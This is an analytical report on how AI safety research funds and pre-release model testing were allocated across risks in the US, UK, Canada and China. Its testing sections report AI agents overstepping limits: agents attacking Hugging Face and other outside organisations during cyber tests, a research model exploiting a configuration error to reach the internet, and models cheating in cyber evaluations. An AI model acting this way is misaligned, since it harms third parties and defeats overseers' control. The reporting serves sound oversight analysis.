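| Canada: research programme at CIFAR | C$27 million, about C$4 million awarded | Awards from June 2025 to March 2026 | Bias, disinformation, cyberattacks, unreliable models, loss of control | 24 projects, many on misinformation, persuasion or alignment |

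Two other European efforts are harder to compare with these. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of high-risk research, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a research programme on mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. That is more than the three British funds in the table combined. The European Commission includes "trustworthy AI" in many broader research calls, so its total spending on the topic is hard to separate out. Its clearest spending on frontier risks is a 2025 tender of about €9 million for help assessing the risks of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the same four risks, so regulation largely set the topics. The tender pays for services to a regulator rather than open research.

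### Coding a call and its awards

Classifying grants by risk category needs a rule that ignores what the funder calls the programme. This one has four parts:

1. Code the call and each award separately, using the harm that the text proposes to prevent.
2. Choose one main heading: misuse, misalignment (including loss of control), present harms, systemic risks or reliability. Reliability covers ordinary failures, where nobody is attacking the system and it has no unintended aim.
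3. Put a project that gives equal weight to several harms under "mixed", and one that mentions no harm under "no stated harm".
4. Add up money if the funder publishes a sum for each project. Otherwise count projects.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, ran the first programme in the table. In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF asked for systems that withstand extreme events and that people can monitor for unsafe behaviour, in settings such as healthcare, criminal justice, transport and finance. The programme therefore falls mainly under reliability. It also falls under misalignment, because NSF's list of undesirable behaviours included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a definition of the term, and NSF welcomed methods for reverse-engineering a model's internal logic. It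 does not fall under misuse, because NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries.

NSF also refused proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy. A year later, Ren and colleagues called this problem safetywashing.

NSF announced the first 11 projects, worth $10.9 million, in autumn 2023. Nine concern reliability. They include a supervisor that can intervene when a home robot or self-driving car is about to do something unsafe, stress tests for autonomous-vehicle software, and control methods for power systems. A Harvard project concerns misalignment, since it seeks theoretical assurance that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour. The last, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, is mixed. According to its summary, it aims to reduce unexpected failures, prevent discrimination and align AI with human values with one set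 of algorithms.

One or two of the 11 projects were about misalignment, depending on how the mixed case is counted. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme, a quarter of the total, and filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". If the first round was typical and the projects were of similar size, less than $1 million of that $5 million paid for work on misalignment.

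NSF's rules probably shaped this result more than any view about which risk was larger. Applicants had to state a precise safety property, list the conditions under which it held, and validate it rigorously. The larger grants also required an experiment on a real system. Control engineers already did this for robots and power grids, but in 2023 hardly anyone could do it for a chatbot.

There seems to be no similar announcement for the second round, but NSF required every proposal's title to begin with "SLES", so an analyst could find the awards in NSF's public database.

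### What the British funds bought

The UK institute offered the Systemic Safety Grants before it was renamed. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports initial funding of £4 million, rising to £8.5 million, with up to £200,000 for each project. UK AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* says the institute wanted research on "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon* lists the institute's examples, which included protection against AI-generated misinformation and against cyberattacks on energy or healthcare systems.

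UK AISI already had "security" in its name when it announced the 20 winners. *Strengthening AI resilience* lists their titles and, separately, seven research headings. Matching the titles to the headings gives roughly seven projects on high-stakes settings such as courts and hospitals, three on workers, three on infrastructure, two on misinformation, two on privacy, two on how AI agents interact, and one on making AI decisions safer. None has discrimination in its title. Four of the 20 are plainly about present harms, which critics of the new name might not have expected. But the applicants had answered a call from 2024, so the awards are weak evidence about what the institute would have chosen under its new name.

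The Challenge Fund is better evidence because it opened on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the renaming. The government's publicity presented it as a security measure. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme on areas critical to national security, such as AI misuse. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four research areas, which are safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Under the coding rule, safeguards are about misuse. Control and alignment, half of the call's research areas, are about models that might act against their operators, a subject that the publicity barely mentioned.

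The projects funded by the Challenge Fund are unknown. The UK government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. The call was still open in July, with a closing date of 1 August, according to a notice on the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2025). UK AISI's *Grants* page describes the fund but lists no awards. The page also does not mention a second phase of the Systemic Safety Grants, which would have used the other £4.5 million.

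The Alignment Project is much larger. The institute asked for work on two problems: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions, and 60 won grants. The success rate was about 7.5%, close to the roughly 6.7% for the Systemic Safety Grants.

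The awards match the call better here, though not perfectly. A team in Tübingen clearly fits, since it will study whether models can tell when someone is testing them, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). A Stanford project fits less clearly. Its researchers are developing a way to train models whose results are easier to predict, and they will also check whether a related technical change speeds up training and improves performance. The institute argues that nobody can steer a training process they cannot predict. That is reasonable, but someone classifying the project by its methods alone would probably label it general machine learning.

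### Canada's programme

Canada publishes the most about its awards, giving a summary of each project and usually the amount awarded. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs the research programme of the country's AI Safety Institute. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) lists the problems the programme aims to address, from algorithmic bias and deepfakes to the loss of human control, and reports C$2.4 million for 12 projects in 2025.

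*CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes the first ten grants, worth C$100,000 each. Two are about misinformation, and others cover privacy, attacks on chatbots, alignment through debate, and safety in automated chemistry laboratories. None is mainly about discrimination, although addressing it was among the programme's stated aims.

CIFAR began funding work on discrimination later, when it changed who could apply. Its second call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), invited researchers in the social sciences and humanities to lead the projects. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes the eight winners. They include a model of AI governance led by Indigenous communities and a project on models that reproduce social biases because they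 do not understand institutions. Three more are about misinformation or political persuasion. CIFAR got a different set of topics by inviting different researchers, without needing a new estimate of any risk.

Between these two rounds, CIFAR funded four Canadian projects through the Alignment Project, at C$165,000 each for one year. Three are about misaligned or rare dangerous behaviour. The fourth uses simulated physics data to study how models learn as they grow. Its summary in Brooks (2026), *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, mentions no harm, so the project falls under "no stated harm" despite the programme's title.

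### The American cancellations of 2025

On 18 April 2025 NSF announced that it was ending awards that did not fit its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. This was unusual because NSF had already agreed to fund the research, and most changes of priority affect only future grants.

Estimates of the NSF cuts vary by source and date. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) put the first wave at around 430 grants worth $328 million, while Eos reported an official count of 402 grants worth $233 million. The directorate figures in Grant Witness' *NSF Summary*, part of a crowdsourced tracker, add up to 1,043 grants worth $616 million. More than half of that money was for science education. The computing directorate lost 85 grants worth $44.6 million. The tracker's counts can include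 reinstated grants, according to Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025).

Only a small part of the cancelled research was on AI harms. The clearest example is a grant to the Rochester Institute of Technology for a tool to detect AI-generated photos and videos (Myers 2025, *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*). For misinformation research as a whole, Indicator found about $7.5 million in unspent money that NSF could take back. Only a fifth of the researchers it contacted had replied, so it scaled the figure up to roughly $30 million. That estimate may be too high, because it assumes non-respondents had lost grants at the same rate, and researchers who had lost one were probably more likely to reply.

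NSF seems to have terminated some grants because of their wording. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for teaching the public about AI, and told Zimmer and Miller (2025) that she suspected the reason was the word "misinformation" in its abstract. NSF gave her no official reason. Researchers evidently worried about vocabulary, because NSF's *Updates on priorities* page includes a question about whether there is a list of words to avoid. The terminations create a stronger incentive to relabel research than any call for proposals, since the wrong word could cost researchers money they already had.

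There seems to be no count of cancelled grants on bias in AI. NSF's director objected to projects whose impact was "limited to subgroups of people based on protected class or characteristics", and many studies of algorithmic discrimination could fit that description. A search for "bias" would not reliably find these studies because, as Grant Witness warns, the word has several meanings in scientific writing. The same problem affected the conference counts.

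### Evidence, politics or partners

The cancellations are the easiest case to explain. In a passage that the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted, NSF said it would not support research on misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech. This objection is to the purpose of the research and would apply however much harm misinformation did. NSF did not argue that the harm had become less likely. The director said the priorities came from Congress, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, denied this in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren's Statement on NSF Terminating Awards* (2025), but the cause was political on either account.

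Less than two months after the American cancellations, Canada, which had the same published evidence on misinformation, put misinformation first in the announcement of its new grants. Politics mattered in Canada too. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme's co-director, Catherine Régis, cited a public inquiry into foreign interference, which had warned that AI could increase disinformation. An inquiry is closer to evidence than an election result is, but other governments had less reason to act on this one because it was a domestic event.

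The American government still favoured some safety research. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, which the defence research agency DARPA would lead with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. It also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. Under the plan, work close to misalignment could continue without being called safety research, while work on some present harms would lose its place in official guidance. The plan had no budget, so it shows the administration's preferences but not what it paid for.

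Politics doesn't explain the Alignment Project well, because ministers had just renamed the institute to stress security. The institute partly cited new evidence, writing that there were already "signs from small-scale experiments" that advanced AI could undermine its intended objectives. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, gave a reason based on neglectedness. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quotes him as saying that alignment research was "not happening fast enough" compared with AI development. Transformer also estimated that Open Philanthropy, which funds Transformer, had spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

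OpenAI, which contributed about a fifth of the total, joined publicly five months after applications had closed. It could have affected how many projects won money, but it is unlikely to have influenced the topic of the call. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences were co-funders from the start, so their influence on the topic is harder to rule out.

In Canada, a partner clearly mattered. In February 2025 the directors of the CIFAR programme said they would begin with known and emerging risks, not the longer-term possibility of AI threatening humanity's survival. A year later they were funding four projects in a British-led programme on misaligned AI. The change was smaller than it looks, because one of their first ten grants had already gone to alignment. But the partnership gave them a ready-made call for proposals and expert support, which made it easy to add more of that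 work.

Canada and Britain also relied on some of the same people. Yoshua Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report*, which guided CIFAR's first choice of topics, and he received one of CIFAR's first ten grants. He also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won a grant from the project. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals submitted to the project. Still, the two countries' decisions to fund alignment should not count as fully independent judgements about the risk.

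Open Philanthropy's role as co-funder best explains the timing of NSF's programme. NSF posted the call on 27 February 2023, before GPT-4 and the pause letter. ChatGPT was only three months old, which left very little time to design a joint programme with a foundation, and Open Philanthropy had been interested in AI safety for much longer.

New evidence of risk does not always bring new money. In February 2026 the British government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By August, UK AISI had posted on its *The Alignment Project* website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. Estimated risk therefore does not seem to be the only thing that sets the budget.

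### How large the sums are

All of these programmes are small next to what the same governments spend on AI, though the available comparisons are rough. When Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was running, NSF said it invested more than $700 million a year in AI. The programme's $10 million a year was about 1.4% of that, or about 1% without Open Philanthropy's share.

The UK institute's three funds come to about £40 million, including the partners' contributions. That is 2% of the government's £2 billion AI plan, or about 5% with ARIA's programme added, though the periods differ and the plan covers much more than research. Canada's C$27 million research programme is equivalent to about 1.4% of its C$2 billion commitment to computing infrastructure. Nicolas Papernot, the programme's other co-director, told Lowey that even the C$2 billion was "really just keeping us afloat".

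Shares this small can change a lot without anyone deliberately moving money between risks. For example, one partner's £5.6 million contribution added more than a third to the Alignment Project's launch budget. The American cuts also did not extend to AI research in general. For 2026 the White House proposed keeping AI funding at its current level while cutting what it called "woke social, behavioral, and economic sciences", according to WBHM's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation*. If Indicator's $30 million estimate is roughly right, NSF withdrew more money from misinformation research in 2025 than it and Open Philanthropy had together offered for research on safe learning systems.

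## Which risks were tested before AI models were released

A research grant may take years to produce a result, but companies and government institutes usually test a new AI model over a few weeks or months. If an event makes testers more worried about a risk, testing should therefore change before grants or conference papers do.

### Measures of testing effort

The obvious measures of testing effort are the number of tests, the length of the report, staff time and cost, but all of them can mislead.

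The number of tests depends on what counts as one. Raconteur's *Inside the UK AI Security Institute* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested 22 models, with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or make them do illicit tasks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months in 2026 building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test whether AI models could break into it. If each attempt counts as a test, Zero Energy adds only one to the total despite the five months of work.

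The length of a report depends on what the tester is willing to publish. A company can publish all its questions about stereotypes, but it has good reason to withhold the details of a biological weapons test. Some testing never becomes public. AISI had published only two detailed evaluations when Raconteur counted 22 models it had tested. Hsiao reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) that the administration had told the US centre that tests models to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading systems. A lack of new reports would therefore not show that the centre had stopped testing.

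Staff time would be the best measure of how much testing each risk received, but no one publishes it by subject. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the company worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries between March and June. It lists their fields, which include child safety, fairness, persuasion and cybersecurity, but not the hours spent on each. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reports that the UK institute spent "thousands of hours" building its first sets of tests, but doesn't break down those hours by subject.

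The computing cost of a successful attack can fall as models become more dangerous. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra typically used $429 of computing to break into Zero Energy, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra used $168. Cost also depends on how much computing the tester allows. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of words) per task in one set of cyber tests and up to 100 million in another, so a higher cost may only reflect a higher limit.

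A cruder comparison, of which subjects each tester covered at all, is more dependable.

### What testers covered

OpenAI has published system cards for its major models since the *GPT-4 System Card* in 2023. The table compares three of these cards, including the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, with tests that government institutes published. "Dangerous capabilities" means tests under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules on severe risks.

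| Model and date | Tester | Main subjects of the published tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI | False information, illicit advice, bias, privacy, cybersecurity, weapons, risky emergent behaviour |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI | Disallowed content, misinformation, bias, dangerous capabilities |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, late 2024 | UK and US institutes | Biology, cyberattacks, reasoning and coding, and safeguards for Claude |
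| GPT-4.5, early 2025 | OpenAI | Harmful content, resistance to misuse, factual errors, bias, dangerous capabilities |
| Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | UK institute | Cyberattacks |
| GPT-6 Astra, September and December 2026 | UK institute | Attacks that nobody asked for, cyberattacks |

OpenAI reported bias tests in all three cards. The institutes tested mostly for dangerous capabilities, and none of their tests in the table covered discrimination. Companies have an immediate reason to check for offensive output, because customers and journalists will find it within days of release. Governments set up the institutes largely to examine dangers that companies might miss or underrate.

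Two other sources allow a rough count by subject. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists the risks that 12 companies cover in their safety policies. AISI published nearly 100 blog posts between February 2024 and October 2026, which give some idea of its research. The table sorts these posts by main subject, based on their titles and summaries, and leaves out those about general methods, several subjects or the institute's organisation.

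| Subject | Company policies, of 12 | UK institute posts, 2024–2025 | UK institute posts, January–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| Autonomy, AI research, deception and loss of control | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Persuasion and other influence on people | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 2 | 0 | 0 |

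Some posts could go under more than one subject, so a difference of one or two posts means little. But the growth in posts on cyberattacks, which made up about one in six posts in 2026, is too large to be explained by how the posts were sorted. The table probably understates work on biology, because that work is riskier to describe in public. The institute's first published results, in May 2024, already included chemistry and biology.

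The policies also treat some risks more strictly than others. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for its Tracked Categories but not for its Research Categories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, notes that OpenAI keeps some risks in the Research Categories because they need more threat modelling, meaning an account of how the capability would lead to severe harm. These risks include self-replication and undermining safeguards. OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025 but now handles it through its usage rules, so a worrying test result on persuasion no longer obliges the company to add safeguards under the framework.

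Access limits what outsiders can test. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the UK institute for the second time in a month, and that OpenAI might also withhold new models. OpenAI had not cut off access altogether, since the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December. When a company withholds a model, the institute cannot test it for any risk before release, however serious it thinks the risk is.

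### The cyber trend

The evidence that cyber testing has increased is stronger than the evidence for most other shifts of effort since 2023. AISI defines the length of each task in its main set of cyber tests as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It then calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

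In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models, meaning the length of task they can complete, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. In a year, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

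The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Others have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) reports a study by the firm Lyptus Research that used ten security professionals and a 50% success rate. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

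AISI's tests are weakest on the longest tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has little data on how long people actually take to do them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so these tasks could no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's ranges, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts on one and 3 of 10 on the other. Both networks were small and had no defenders.

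Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security gives a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the time of just over five hours in The Jakarta Post was probably one of its fastest runs. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no people were defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

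On 1 September 2026, before these results came out, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. Under the framework, Critical means a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent", and the company must have safeguards in place while developing the model.

These findings justify revising estimates of risk, although they concern what models can do more than how much harm they will cause. A funder or institute that moved effort into cyber testing in 2026 had good evidence for doing so.

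### Whether testing came before the results

Cyber testing began well before the trend was visible. OpenAI covered cybersecurity in its 2023 system card, and the UK institute included it in its first published tests in 2024, when models completed few tasks even at apprentice level. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore can't explain why testers first chose to cover cyberattacks.

The April evaluation of Mythos Preview does explain why the institute increased its cyber work. The evaluation was the third of the institute's seven cyber posts in 2026, and the institute had already built two ranges by then. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it built a series of harder ranges after the evaluation. If Zero Energy took five months and the results came out on 1 December, work on it must have started by about the beginning of July, before the attack on Hugging Face.

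The institute may have built harder tests partly because models were solving every task in the old ones, which would be a reason to replace them even if the danger was unchanged. Cyber tests are also relatively easy to score, because the model either gains control of the target or doesn't. Measuring whether a model would help a novice in biology can require a slow and expensive laboratory trial. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described gains in both fields, including models that helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work. If the amount of published work depended only on the evidence, work on biology should have grown more than it did, though secrecy could explain some of the gap.

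The American government's timing is harder to interpret. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that by 4 August 2026 the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies. Officials can finalise a framework quickly only if they have already drafted most of it, so the break-ins may have sped up the work without starting it.

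### Incidents during testing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

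The UK institute discovered an incident of its own on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber test with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained episode, so these rates are a poor guide to how often such actions would happen again.

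The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as testers commonly did. The agents had not escaped from the test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible to finish without going beyond its scope. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The table lists the main halts and what followed them.

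| Organisation and event | What it halted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July attack on Hugging Face | Some training of its latest models | A wide review of agents' activity, after which it notified more than 100 organisations |
| UK institute, July incident | All related tests within an hour, then its highest-risk cyber tests | Most testing resumed around 1 October |
| OpenAI, September incident | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |

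The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* describes the September halt as OpenAI's second in three months. Anthropic also announced in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

Before it resumed testing, the UK institute tightened controls on internet access, began to monitor tests while they ran, and reassessed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI added a new kind of test, in which teams of agents tried to break out of its restricted research systems, and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found further weaknesses in a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems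 earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

This is the clearest case of effort following an event. The institute stopped its tests within an hour of discovering the problem, and the changes match the causes it identified. Public attention can't have prompted the halt, because the institute acted before telling anyone outside.

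OpenAI probably halted training in September before it disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, so the halt was probably not a response to publicity. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the halt, which puts its start at about 20 September. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), however, says the decision came hours after the disclosure. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* (2026) dates the research model's internet access to 2 September, which may be an error for the 20th.

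Earlier evidence had much less effect than the incidents. In March, the UK institute published a test of whether agents could break out of the restricted systems that testers keep them in. On 21 July, a week before its own incident, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It still left internet access open in its cyber tests, and changed its practice only after the incident. The institute later wrote that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited the decision quickly enough as models improved.

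On 28 September the institute also published a new evaluation, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks that nobody had asked for in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The evaluation tests for misalignment, but incidents during misuse tests had made it urgent. An analyst who sorts tests by category could miss this connection.

The incidents also led the UK institute to suspend its riskiest cyber tests for about two months, while concern about cyberattacks was rising. A count of tests run in August and September would therefore show fewer tests for the risk that worried testers most.

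The idea for the October US guidance on such incidents predates the July attack, though the attack may have raised its priority. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance's ten voluntary practices build on a workshop held in May and a recommendation in the AI Action Plan.

### Subjects that received little testing

Discrimination, privacy and several other present harms received little attention throughout. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the only published count across many models. For each of 186 models, the researchers scored the developer's release reports on seven subjects. A score of 0 means no reported evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result.

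The yearly averages here come from the study's quarterly figures, weighted by the number of models. The study does not cover weapons or cyberattacks, so it can't show whether those subjects would have scored higher.

| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
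| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Working conditions of data and moderation staff | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Reporting on bias fell by more than a third between 2022 and 2025, while reporting on privacy was low in every year. Reuel and colleagues also found this decline in bias reporting when they compared successive models from the same developer. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent one.

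However, the average for bias varies a lot from quarter to quarter. It was 0.32 for the 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 for the 11 released in the third. It depends heavily on which developers release models in a given quarter, because their averages range from 0.27 for the French company Mistral to 1.22 for Anthropic, 1.47 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google. Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies most associated with talk of catastrophic risk, reported more on bias than Mistral did, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the distraction explanation.

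The same study found that outside researchers evaluated these harms in far more detail than developers did, with an average score of 2.64 compared with 0.77. The comparison favors the outside researchers because Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies of each subject. A researcher who ignored bias would not be in the sample, whereas a developer who ignored it scored 0. The developers' average may also include reports published after release, since the quarterly figures for release reports average only about 0.56. Outside researchers fill some of the gap, but they usually publish too late to influence the release.

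Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models and asked why they reported so little. One said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. Politics is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the average for bias had already dropped from 0.87 in the second quarter of 2024 to 0.23 in the third, before Donald Trump won the November election. Another said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad.

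Another interviewee thought bias depended too much on context for a general test, and one said sensitive content was easier to define and measure. One interviewee said evaluations often went ahead only if they helped people adopt the product, affected business results or were required by regulation. Toxic output is known to threaten a company's reputation, which helps to explain why sensitive content scored highest among the harms in model outputs over the whole period. Ten anonymous interviews can't establish how common these reasons are, but the reasons fit the convenience explanation better than any of the others.

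The UK institute's reasons were different. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* described a societal impacts team that would study how AI systems affect the people who use them. The institute published research on persuasion, voters and flattery by chatbots, but as separate studies instead of checks on new models before release. Time may be the reason, since its persuasion experiment needed tens of thousands of participants, whereas an automated cyber test needs none. Discrimination had no team, and in February 2025 ministers formally put it outside the institute's remit.

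## Chinese AI safety research compared with Western research

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change a Chinese ministry could not easily have made, because both names would normally have the same Chinese translation. Anyone counting Chinese papers on AI *anquan* for English readers has to decide which are about safety, and the total depends heavily on that decision.

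The most detailed counts of papers come from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that researches AI safety and promotes international cooperation on it. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counts only papers on "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models and narrow systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. It excludes papers on the data security of models, the theft of trained models, and the physical security of AI facilities. It includes papers on misuse for cyberattacks and weapons, and on the resistance of models to attack, because these topics belong to both safety and security.

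The rule excludes much of what Chinese institutions do under the heading of *anquan*. Concordia AI found that several influential industry associations had set up AI safety and security projects, but that these dealt mainly with content and data. Concordia AI took its scope from the British-led Bletchley summit of 2023, so it measured how much Chinese research fitted a category that the summit had made prominent. A count based on how Chinese officials use *anquan* would probably be larger and cover a different mix of topics.

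### Concordia AI's counts

The 2024 dataset covers papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. Concordia AI released a new edition of the report in July 2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the new edition's main totals.

| Period | Frontier safety papers per month | Key research groups |
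|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 on average | 13, under a looser rule |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | – |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28, of which 20 at universities |

Monthly output in April 2026 was nearly four times the early 2024 average. The 58% rise between the last two rows is less certain because each row covers a single month, and papers tend to bunch around conference deadlines. The number of groups is also hard to interpret. In 2024 a group qualified if one of its senior researchers had guided at least three frontier safety papers, a threshold that becomes easier to meet as the literature grows.

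Alignment was the largest topic in the 2024 count. It covered training models to follow social norms, removing dangerous knowledge from them, and testing whether their values stay the same across languages. Chinese researchers had also begun to test models for power-seeking and for help with chemical or biological misuse, whereas earlier tests had concentrated on toxicity, bias and content.

Concordia AI found little interpretability work in Chinese safety research, whereas Silva and Oduro found that it made up about a third of safety papers at the main conferences in 2025. Much of this difference may come from definitions, because Silva and Oduro included work on toy models and Concordia AI counted only research on large models. Concordia AI says this partly explains its low number, since much Chinese interpretability work uses smaller models. Laboratories short of advanced chips have good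 reason to work on small models, so a shortage of computing could make Chinese interpretability research look rarer than it is.

The conferences are also a poor measure of Western research. Ling reported in the *South China Morning Post* in 2026 that mainland China accounted for about 44% of the total among the 50 institutions that contributed most to that year's ICLR. A pooled count therefore hides differences between countries. If Chinese authors wrote 30% of the safety papers and a tenth of those were on interpretability, about 43% of the other safety papers would have to be on interpretability for the overall share to be a third.

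The nationality of a research group is also hard to assign. The key groups Concordia AI identified in 2024 included Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in China, and a team at the Chinese company ByteDance whose safety researchers worked in the United States.

### What Chinese officials emphasise

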